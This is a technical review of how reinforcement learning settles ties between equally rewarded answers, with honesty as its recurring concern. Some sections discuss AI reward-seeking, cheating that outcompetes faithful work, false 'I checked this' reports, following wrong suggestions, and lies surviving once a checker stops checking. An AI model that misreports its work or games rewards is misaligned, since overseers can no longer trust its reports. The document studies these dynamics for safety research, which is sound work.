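GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if the reference model gives one correct answer far more often than another, the best policy will too, however long training continues and whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore doesn't help a developer who hopes that reinforcement learning will bring out a rare but honest answer. But if the model already favors honest answers among the correct ones, the penalty favors preserving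 that preference, which the reward alone does not.

The penalty also opposes both kinds of drift. If ordinary policy gradient has pushed the ratio of A to B above 4 to 3, moving back lowers the penalty without lowering the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tested this with 100 possible actions, of which two separate blocks of 25 earned a reward. GRPO kept both blocks in use at every positive β tested.

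The same paper also studies self-distillation, where the penalty is not enough. In this method, a copy of the model is given a correct answer, and this teacher then scores the original model's attempts word by word. It gives higher scores to attempts that resemble the answer it was given, which is usually a common one. In the test with 100 actions, the model settled on whichever rewarded block it had slightly favoured at the start, and no value of β prevented this. A and B would no longer be tied under such training, even though the checker still treats them alike. If most of the correct examples contained a false claim of double-checking, the teacher would give higher scores to answers that made the same claim.

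In language models, the results for the KL penalty are mixed. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at six penalty strengths (β from 0.001 to 0.3) and compared the penalty with a method that repeatedly trains on stored correct solutions. On the PantryPlan task, the largest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, close to the initial model's 0.91, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than with stored solutions. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 21% within eight attempts under the same penalty, compared with 82% with stored solutions, and diversity was still low. A penalty strong enough to preserve the starting mixture on one task can therefore prevent the model from learning another.

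### When the model cannot represent the ideal mixture

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines what happens as β approaches zero. With a right-or-wrong reward, no penalty and more than one correct answer, infinitely many policies are best, because the correct answers can share the probability in any proportions. A small penalty selects one of these policies, which he calls the filtered model. This is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1. In the three-answer example it is the mixture of 4/7 and 3/7, which natural policy gradient also reaches.

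That result assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to answers, and a language model may not be able to represent the filtered model. It produces text one token at a time, so to reproduce the filtered model's mixture of answers it would have to coordinate its choices across whole answers. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier. When β is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs a large departure from the reference model. Dymetman gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and closely matches the filtered model, while another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once β falls below about 0.06, the objective ranks the second policy higher. If the model can't represent a policy that is both accurate and varied, training will tend towards the concentrated one.

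He demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possibilities. The policy chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't check directly whether the last token matches the first. It can still succeed by repeating the same token three times. Starting from a reference model that was right about 35% of the time, he maximized reward minus penalty for various values of β, with these results:

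| β | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000: 37%, with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 000: 63%; 111: 20%; 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 000: 99.6% |

The filtered model would give about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the policy stopped producing. All nine correct sequences earn the same reward, but the policies this model can learn don't, because it can produce 000 reliably but can't produce the full mixture without also making mistakes.

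This could work against truthful reports. A true report has to vary with what the model knows, whereas a stock phrase such as "I checked this twice" can be the same every time. If a model of limited capacity makes fewer errors when it uses the stock phrase, it will earn more reward with the phrase, even though the checker ignores it. The opposite could happen when the truth is simpler to produce than a consistent lie. Dymetman didn't test honesty, so this is an extension of his argument.

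Limited capacity was only one cause of collapse in his experiment. When he allowed the last token to depend on both earlier ones, the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when trained from the reference model with a small β. Starting instead from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. So the order in which a developer applies the penalties can affect which tied answers survive.

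### Evidence that training splits ties evenly or unevenly

A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some optimal solutions and not others. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that this bias works against collapse in one algorithm, where an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their long-run value. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, so the highest-entropy optimal policy chooses equally among all the best actions in every situation. The paper shows that, with high probability, the actor stays within a fixed distance of that policy throughout training, although nothing in the algorithm explicitly rewards variety.

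The proof requires finitely many situations and actions, and both the rewards and the movement between situations must be linear functions of the features that the algorithm observes. Some optimal policy must be able to get from any situation to any other. The actor must start with all its weights at zero, so that every action is equally likely, and it must take small steps. Between steps, the critic must collect many samples, roughly in proportion to the square of the planned number of actor updates.

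These conditions explain much of the result. When the algorithm treats each situation separately, its actor update is the same as natural policy gradient, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of tied actions. A policy that starts with equal probabilities therefore keeps its tied actions roughly equally likely, apart from errors in the critic. If two tied actions started at 0.4 and 0.3, the same update would keep them unequal. The guaranteed distance is also loose. In a single decision among three answers, two of them tied for best, it rules out a policy that never gives the honest answer but would permit one that gives it only about 0.4% of the time.

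By contrast, Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, found that policies trained with REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient, tended to favour one of two equally good moves. An agent moved through a small walled grid towards a goal. When the goal lay diagonally from the agent, two moves, such as up and left, were often equally good. Charniak recorded the difference between the probabilities of the two moves and averaged it over all such positions. An even split would score 0, always choosing the same move would score 1, and splits chosen at random would average 0.5. The trained policies scored between 0.70 and 0.81, depending on how many versions of the grid they had trained on. If the policy uses only the two best moves, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a split of 90% to 10%.

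The moves began with nearly equal probabilities, so the imbalance developed during training. We would expect this from the ordinary policy gradient equation, although the experiment also reused old games and adjusted step sizes automatically, and either could have contributed. Adding a term that rewarded more even choices lowered the scores only to between 0.54 and 0.67, and made the agent's routes less efficient. Charniak reports that an actor-critic method didn't solve the problem either. Its critic correctly gave the two moves similar values, but the policy still came to favour one of them.

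The proof and the gridworld experiment are consistent because the experiment used a neural network and a different update. Together they show that knowing a method is "actor-critic" or "policy gradient" isn't enough to predict what it will do when actions tie. To predict how an agent will choose between telling the truth and lying when both earn the same reward, we would also need to know the exact update rule, the starting probabilities and the accuracy of the critic.

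### Making tied answers equally likely

If the likelier answer gains because the model samples it more often, one remedy is to cancel that effect. Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. The equation for two tied answers then becomes

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = −(p₁ − p₂) × (the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes).

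In the three-answer example, the right-hand side starts at −0.1 × 2 = −0.2, so the gap shrinks and the policy approaches 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In practice, the method estimates each answer's probability from the answer's frequency in the sampled group. If a group of eight contains four As, three Bs and one C, each A earns 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 and each B earns 1 ÷ 0.375 = 2.67, so the As earn 8 in total, and so do the Bs. A minimum on the estimated probability keeps very rare answers from earning enormous rewards.

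In a small grid experiment from the same paper, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. An agent trained with GRPO found both early in training, then went to the first almost every time, even with a bonus for varied actions. With inverse probability scaling, the agent kept visiting both about equally often. The result suggests that the number of ways to produce an answer can determine which of two equally rewarded answers training favors. If there are many ways to phrase a false assurance and few ways to phrase an accurate one, the false assurance may start with more total probability, and training may then increase it further.

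The researchers also trained Gemma-3 4B, a language model, on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured the share of them it could find. Scaling raised that share from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for logical expressions. Lochab and colleagues use a different correction, a penalty on uneven probabilities among the correct answers. It increased by up to 10 percentage points the share of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

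These methods aim to make equally rewarded answers equally likely, which makes sense when the answers are different proofs or molecules but less sense when one of them is a lie. If a model starts out giving the honest answer 99% of the time, inverse probability scaling would move it towards giving the dishonest one half the time, provided it sampled the lie often enough to learn from it.

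## How pretraining and shared weights settle ties in language models

The equations for tied answers treat each question separately, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Rewards on one kind of question can therefore break a tie on another.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, strongly influences how the model settles ties. It determines which habits the model starts with and which of those habits depend on the same weights.

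### How reward on one task can decide a tie on another

Suppose a developer trains a model on two kinds of questions. On checkable questions, the model verifies its answer with a calculator, and a checker compares a log with the model's account of its work. The accurate account, "I checked this", earns a reward of 1, and an inaccurate one earns 0. On open questions, the model has no calculator and the checker ignores the account, so true and false accounts earn the same reward.

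Suppose the log-odds of a habit are the sum of two scores, one shared by checkable and open questions and one specific to each kind. Training on checkable questions raises the shared score and the checkable score equally, so the log-odds on open questions rise half as fast, even though the reward on open questions contributes nothing. If both log-odds start at 0 (a probability of 50%), the habit's probability reaches 88% on open questions (log-odds of 2) by the time it reaches 98% on checkable ones (log-odds of 4).

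The shared score's effect on honesty depends on what the score controls. On open questions, honest accounts rise to 88% if it controls whether the model describes what it did, but false accounts rise to 88% if it controls whether the model writes "I checked this", because the model checked nothing. Both habits earn full reward on checkable questions. They would earn different rewards if the calculator sometimes failed during training, because the accurate account would then be "I could not check this".

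In a larger network, let g₁ list how strongly each weight affects the log-odds of the habit on checkable questions, and let g₂ list the same for open questions. A small update that rewards the habit on checkable questions changes its log-odds on open questions in proportion to g₁ · g₂, the sum of the products of matching entries. The habit becomes more common on open questions if this sum is positive and rarer if it is negative. If the sum is zero, the tie remains.

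Some evidence suggests that rewarding honesty in some settings can strengthen it in others. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI study with open models, using GRPO to reward traits such as truthfulness. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in subjects outside its training, scored better on alignment benchmarks, and was less affected by prompts that assigned it a bad persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

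Spillover can also make a model less truthful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment that trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Suggestions had almost no influence on the models from the 10% and 25% runs, or on models trained without suggestions.

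Training never directly rewarded agreeing with the suggestion, but agreeing and disagreeing probably didn't earn the same reward. A weak model can get more reward by copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time than by doing the arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows a useful habit spreading to questions where it does harm. Spillover would settle a tie in the same way, but the experiment doesn't isolate an exact tie.

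The same paper describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can read from the output, it says that

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The trait spreads if outputs that have it gain probability, whatever the reason for the gain. In the experiment with suggestions, estimates from the equation came within 0.033 of the measured change. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the equation is true by definition once ω is known. It accounts for a change that has happened, and the researchers say that it does not forecast the next one.

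They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on school mathematics. Features that accompanied reward at the start generally became more active, those that accompanied failure became less active, and unrelated features changed little overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although accuracy kept improving after that. If honesty spreads in the same way, a few early updates could matter more than the rest of the run.

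Reward can select a whole way of behaving. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) used models that could answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob, and two datasets containing the same questions. Reinforcement learning on Bob's dataset raised accuracy there and lowered it to 0% on Alice's. The probability of answering as Bob approached 1, so the model had stopped using the policy that worked on Alice's dataset rather than lost the ability to answer the questions.

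### What the maximum-margin result does and does not explain

The classical result on how gradient training selects among equally good solutions concerns classifiers. Suppose the highest-scoring genuine email has a score of 3 and the lowest-scoring spam email has a score of 7. Any cut-off between 3 and 7 sorts the emails perfectly. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent with the standard logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin separator, the one furthest from the nearest examples on either side. Here the cut-off tends to 5, wherever training starts.

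This was an early and influential example of implicit bias, because the algorithm had not been designed to find a wide margin. But we can infer little from it about honesty in a language model. The theorem covers a linear classifier that learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy learns from its own answers, so a change in its habits also changes its later data. The classifier's starting point stops mattering, but policy gradient can preserve or enlarge an initial preference between tied answers. There is also no known reason for the honest solution to have the larger margin.

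### Training a model with coin flips

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by training a language model with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned to each answer at random. All possible answers, right or wrong, had the same expected reward, so they were exactly tied. Individual answers still earned different rewards, so GRPO still updated the model.

*Spurious Rewards* reports results on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, started at about 49% accuracy and gained 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. But OLMo2-7B gained only from correct rewards, and Llama models got worse with random ones.

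A habit from pretraining seems to explain part of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code, even when it cannot run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with uninformative rewards raised the share of such answers from about 65% to more than 90%, and that this style was associated with higher accuracy. So when the reward was tied, training strengthened a habit that was already common and happened to be useful.

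Some of the 21.4-point gain may reflect the model learning to present its existing ability properly. The researchers later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an odd prompt, without any training, improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize the starting scores used in several studies of this kind, including this one, and argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model when its prompt contains a few solved examples.

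### Clipping, contamination and model strength

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of one). The limit is usually 20% of the old probability, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, and without clipping these changes should roughly cancel. Clipping removes some of the upward changes, and it limits unlikely tokens after a smaller increase, so likely tokens gain probability overall.

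Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point. They calculate that the ordinary update signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping removes. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because under random rewards the ordinary signal mostly cancels over thousands of samples, while a small bias accumulates. Their experiment is stronger evidence, because accuracy often rose when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, but accuracy could rise with either more or less variety.

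Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included the benchmark's problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. That would explain why Qwen gained so much more than other model families on a public benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before the run became unstable. They also found improvement with clipping. But they note that this model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorized answers could still explain the gains. Their better evidence against contamination is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may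 also be contaminated, did not gain as much.

They propose that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. In a group of G answers with n correct ones, let the damage be the part of the usual push towards correct answers that random rewards take away. Its expected value is

n(G − n)/G.

For a group of 16, the expected damage is 4 when 8 answers are correct, 3 when 12 are, and 1.75 when 14 are. This decline helps explain why training was steadier for stronger models. It does not explain why they improved, because the expected damage cancels the whole push that correct rewards would have given, leaving nothing on average to favour right answers over wrong ones. The expected damage is also 3 when only 4 of the 16 are correct, so a low value does not by itself identify a strong model.

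The experiments support the idea that a model's strength relative to the task matters. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of its answers. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun mid-training on more carefully chosen data. They stored a set of answers from each version, attached random rewards, and trained both versions on both sets. There were 16 runs for each combination, on synthetic arithmetic problems:

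| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

With the same answers and the same coin flips, the later version gained more from either set. The same number of wrong answers earned a reward for both, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. Memorized benchmark answers also cannot easily explain gains on newly generated problems.

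But the gains were erratic. The average gain was only 4.5 points, even though the best result was 80%, so most runs changed little. In ordinary training, where each model learned from its own answers, the average effect of random rewards on twelve mid-training versions ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three. Luck in the early samples probably matters as much here as in the small examples of tied answers.

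A small amount of additional pretraining could change the outcome. After 3,896 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2 gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. Another 5 billion tokens, about 0.1% more data, raised the average gain from random rewards to 26.8 points, with four of eight runs finishing between 59% and 77.5%. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the reward alone.

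The gains also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run rose above 23%. The instruction presumably prompted useful habits even without a problem to solve, and random updates could then strengthen those habits.

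In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty rewards and treat the cause of these gains as an open question. The theory they summarize measures a checker by J, which is 1 minus the rate at which it accepts wrong answers minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. Random rewards make both rates one half, so J is 0 and the theory predicts drift with no tendency to improve. In one study in the review that fits this prediction, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500 even when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, but it did not learn when they were reversed for half.

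The mechanism is therefore unsettled, but across the experiments the outcome of a tie depends heavily on the starting model. The experiments measured mathematical accuracy, so they do not show whether honesty would increase or decrease.

### Which habits reinforcement learning amplifies

Researchers cannot inspect the pretraining data of most commercial models, which makes it hard to trace a model's behavior to its source. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data written in different formats. Reinforcement learning then made one format dominate the others. Models of different sizes settled on different formats even when trained on the same mixture, so a format's share of the data did not determine which one became dominant.

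Training can also amplify a pattern because it earns more reward, in which case no tie is being broken. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that already had more than one reasoning pattern, on sets in which 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems were best solved by reasoning forwards. Accuracy became nearly perfect in every case, and the share of forward reasoning closely matched the share of problems best solved that way. Training had matched each problem to the pattern that earned more, although the 90% run alone could look like a general preference for forward reasoning. The Qwen models' use of code is better evidence about ties, because it increased even when rewards carried no information.

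A habit's starting frequency can even outweigh a difference in reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that could use a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer when that was the better choice. When the agents tried the hammer often enough, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the base model's reward and the best possible reward. Training kept rewarding the key when the agents rarely tried the hammer, and it cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

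The number of times an agent tried the hammer at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run as a whole had begun to improve was a better predictor, as we would expect if the decisions share weights. The same could be true of honest answers in a language model. If a model admits ignorance once in 10,000 answers, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight answers will contain an admission, so even a large reward for admitting ignorance would seldom have any effect. Meanwhile, habits that earn reward on other questions could make admissions rarer.

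### Motives that earn the same reward

Ties also arise between the reasons for an action. A model might report a bug because it tends to be truthful or because it expects the grader to reward the report. Both reasons lead to the same output and the same reward. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) describes reward as strengthening whichever motivation produced the behaviour, at the expense of others that could have produced it, and describes this effect as spreading to similar tasks.

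In 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, built a toy model of this in which training selects among three internal patterns. An ineffective pattern usually fails, while an aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often during training. As with tied answers, whichever of the successful patterns starts out more likely takes over. Because the two act identically on the training task, runs that begin with different mixtures of them produce identical training curves, and nobody could tell from the reward which kind of model a run was producing. In new situations, only the aligned pattern still succeeds.

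Geodesic also considers a case without a tie. A faithful approach solves 80% of tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always earns 1. Suppose the model starts by using the faithful approach 20% of the time, cheating 1% of the time and failing otherwise. Its average reward is then 0.17. Under ordinary policy gradient, the score for the faithful approach initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126, and the score for cheating at 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.0083. The faithful approach therefore gains about 15 times as fast, although it earns less. Cheating still wins eventually, once failures are rare and the updates depend mainly on the difference in reward between the two approaches. With small batches of samples, the model might also discover cheating early by chance.

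A policy that starts out favouring honesty can therefore stay honest when honesty and dishonesty are rewarded equally, but if dishonesty is rewarded more, that start only delays the shift to dishonesty. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof that the same thing happens in language models. They cover a single task, so they leave out the sharing of weights across tasks that makes large models different.

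*Physics of RL* extends the idea to many tasks. In its model, each attempt is either reward-seeking, where the AI reasons about what will earn reward, or direct, where it relies on habits suited to the task. Each approach has its own level of skill, which improves with use. Both can eventually earn full reward, so they end up tied, but they may improve at different speeds before then. The approach that improves faster becomes more common, gets more practice and improves faster still.

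The number of training environments matters because skill can transfer between them. Suppose that when a reward-seeker practices in one environment, it improves a tenth as much in every other, while a direct habit improves only a hundredth as much. With 100 environments used equally, the reward-seeker improves at about 10.9 times its single-environment rate (1 + 99 × 0.1), compared with about 2 times for the direct habit. In the essay's simulations, more varied training could offset a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. The number of environments needed rose roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

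This conclusion depends on reward-seeking transferring at least as well as direct habits and having some advantage in skill. The model also assumes that learning to do a task directly does not help a reward-seeker do it, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. A commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well without reward-seeking. The same reasoning might apply to honesty, since a general habit of describing one's work accurately would also benefit from varied training if it transferred well and did not reduce reward.

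Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. Its method, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computing over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

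Whether ordinary training has this effect seems to depend on the model. The earlier work on OpenAI's o3 found that reasoning about the grader increased during reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the related finding that such training makes models side with their grader. The study compared published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and found no such effect. The two models differ in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and either could be responsible. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train copies of one model with the same amount of compute and vary only the number of environments.

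## Which equilibria a learning process can hold

In the examples so far, each answer earned a fixed reward. When the reward depends on what another learner does, training can create a tie between answers that initially earned different rewards.

### A checker that learns not to check

A reporter can tell the truth or lie. It earns 1 either way, unless it lies and a checker inspects the lie, in which case it earns 0. Each check reduces the checker's payoff by c. Telling the truth is weakly dominant for the reporter because it never earns less than lying, and it earns more on average whenever there is some chance of a check.

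Suppose both players learn by replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which an action becomes more common at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. For a softmax policy, this is the same rule as natural policy gradient. Let x be the probability of truth and y the probability of a check. Truth earns 1 and a lie earns 1 − y on average, so

d/dt log(x/(1 − x)) = y and d/dt log(y/(1 − y)) = −c.

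The odds of truth rise only while the checker is still checking, and checks become steadily rarer. The second equation is the same as dy/dt = −cy(1 − y), which lets us add up all the checking that will ever take place:

∫ y dt = (1/c) × ∫ dy/(1 − y) = −log(1 − y₀)/c,

where y₀ is the initial checking rate and the second integral runs from 0 to y₀. The odds of truth therefore grow by a factor of (1 − y₀)^(−1/c) and no further.

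With y₀ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the factor is 4. If a reporter starts out truthful 10% of the time, its odds of being truthful rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Most of the increase happens early. By time 10, the checking rate is below 1% and the reporter is truthful 30.5% of the time.

Other starting points give very different results. This is the final probability of truth when it starts at 10%:

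| Initial checking rate | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 12% | 24% |
| 50% | 18% | 31% | 99% |
| 90% | 53% | 92% | almost 100% |

Truth-telling is weakly dominant in all nine cases. It almost completely replaces lying when each check subtracts little from the checker's payoff and checking is fairly common at the start, because checking then lasts long enough to remove most of the lies. Doubling the checker's learning rate has the same effect as doubling what each check subtracts from its payoff, so the outcome depends on the two learning rates as well as the payoffs.

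Evolutionary game theorists have long known that weakly dominated actions can survive. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, showed that a broad class of evolutionary processes eliminates strictly dominated actions, which always earn less than some alternative. The share of such an action falls at a steady minimum rate, so it shrinks towards zero. The share of a weakly dominated action falls only while the situations in which it earns less keep occurring, and in the checker game learning removes those situations.

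### How small disturbances settle the outcome

Once checking has died out, every mixture of truth and lies is a Nash equilibrium, because the reporter gains nothing by changing the mixture and the checker gains nothing by checking. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, point out that models of learning typically produce connected sets of equilibria like this one rather than isolated points. They argue that such models should include small disturbances, because the stability of these sets can depend critically on the disturbances.

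If both players experiment a little, each policy moves towards an even split at a small rate m. With c = 0.5, the checking rate then settles near m instead of falling to zero. The remaining checks raise the reporter's probability of telling the truth, x, at a rate of mx(1 − x), while the reporter's own experiments pull it back towards one half at a rate of m(x − 1/2). The two rates are equal when x² = 1/2, so x settles at about 71%. Because m cancels out, even very slight experimentation leads to 71% from any starting point, although a smaller m makes the process slower.

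The reporter settles at telling the truth about 52% of the time if it experiments ten times as much as the checker, and about 95% of the time if the checker experiments ten times as much as the reporter. Disturbances too small to visibly affect anyone's average reward can therefore determine how honest the reporter becomes. Paying the checker to keep checking would also keep discouraging lies.

### Why strict equilibria attract learners

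The most general theorems about these questions concern a family of methods called follow the regularized leader (FTRL). Each player keeps a running total of what each action has earned, or would have earned, and plays actions with higher totals more often. A penalty on extreme choices, called a regularizer, keeps the player from switching immediately to the action with the highest total. The most common penalty produces a softmax policy whose scores are these totals. In continuous time, this policy follows the replicator dynamics of the checker game.

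An equilibrium is stable if play that starts near it stays near it, and attracting if play that starts near it converges to it. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves that under follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) learning, in almost all games, a Nash equilibrium is both stable and attracting if and only if it is strict, meaning that any player who changes action alone earns less. Because the players receive noisy information, the guarantee holds with a probability as close to 1 as desired. It also holds when players see only the payoff of the action they took, as a policy does when it learns from its own sampled outputs.

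Strict equilibria attract because the equilibrium action's lead grows faster than the accumulated random errors. Suppose the action earns 0.1 more per round than any alternative, and the random errors in each round have a typical size of 1. With a constant step size, the lead and the accumulated errors are both about 10 after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the lead is about 1,000, but the accumulated errors are only about 100 because they partly cancel. A player that starts with a large enough lead is therefore unlikely to lose it early, and becomes less likely to lose it over time.

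A learning process cannot keep play arbitrarily close to a mixed equilibrium, where some player divides its choices between two or more actions. Those actions earn the same on average but usually not in a given round, and each difference shifts the player's probabilities by an amount that depends on the step size.

*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for learning in continuous time without noise. The proof follows a set of possible starting points, described by the players' running totals. How fast a player's totals change depends on what the other players do, not on the player's own totals. The set can therefore move and change shape, but its volume stays the same. A mixed equilibrium corresponds to fixed gaps between totals, so the set would have to shrink to converge there.

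A pure equilibrium does not require the cloud to shrink, because an action's lead can grow without limit. Suppose the lead ranges from 4 to 6 across the cloud, so the action's probability ranges from 98.2% to 99.8%. If every lead grows by 5, the cloud stays just as wide, but every probability is above 99.98%.

Both papers exclude games with certain exact ties. The excluded games include the ones that matter for weak incentive compatibility, in which truth is a pure equilibrium and an unused lie earns exactly as much. Such ties would almost never occur if payoffs were chosen at random, but a second-price auction creates them by design.

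### Stable sets include the tied actions

A later theorem covers every finite game and applies to sets of actions instead of single equilibria. For example, a set might let the reporter tell the truth or lie but require the checker not to check. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability Under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) calls such a set closed under better replies if any player who leaves it while the others stay earns strictly less. The paper proves that the mixtures of actions in a set are stable and attracting under FTRL if and only if the set is closed in this sense. The result requires a regularizer that keeps every probability above zero, as the most common one does.

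This definition counts a reply as "better" even if it is only equally good. A stable and attracting set must therefore contain every action that gives a player the same payoff as their current action.

Half of the proof resembles the argument for strict equilibria. If leaving the set always lowers a player's payoff, the cumulative payoffs of outside actions fall steadily further behind, so those actions disappear. With the most common regularizer, their probabilities shrink exponentially as the step sizes add up. The other half concerns a set that leaves out a tied action. Such a set could attract nearby play only if learning eliminated that action, but FTRL eliminates only actions whose cumulative payoffs fall behind, and a tie does not cause that.

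In the checker game, truth without checking is not a closed set, because the reporter earns just as much by lying when there is no checking. The smallest closed set includes both truth and lying but no checking. The theorem therefore predicts that checking will die out, but not how often the reporter will lie.

Ties can matter even more when other players react to them. Boone and Mertikopoulos mention the entry deterrence game, in which a company considers entering a market and the existing seller threatens a price war that would hurt both. As long as the newcomer stays out, the seller earns the same whether it keeps the threat or drops it, so "stay out" can be part of an equilibrium. But if the threat weakens enough while it is untested, entering becomes profitable and play leaves the equilibrium. Similarly, when people rely on a reporter because it is usually honest, its lies could become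 common without reducing its payoff until those people stopped listening.

### What the theorems leave open

An equilibrium can persist even if it does not attract learners. Under replicator dynamics, the odds of truth in the checker game never fall, so a reporter that is truthful 99% of the time will remain at least that truthful after checking ends. But because truth and lying are then tied, nothing would correct a later shift towards lying.

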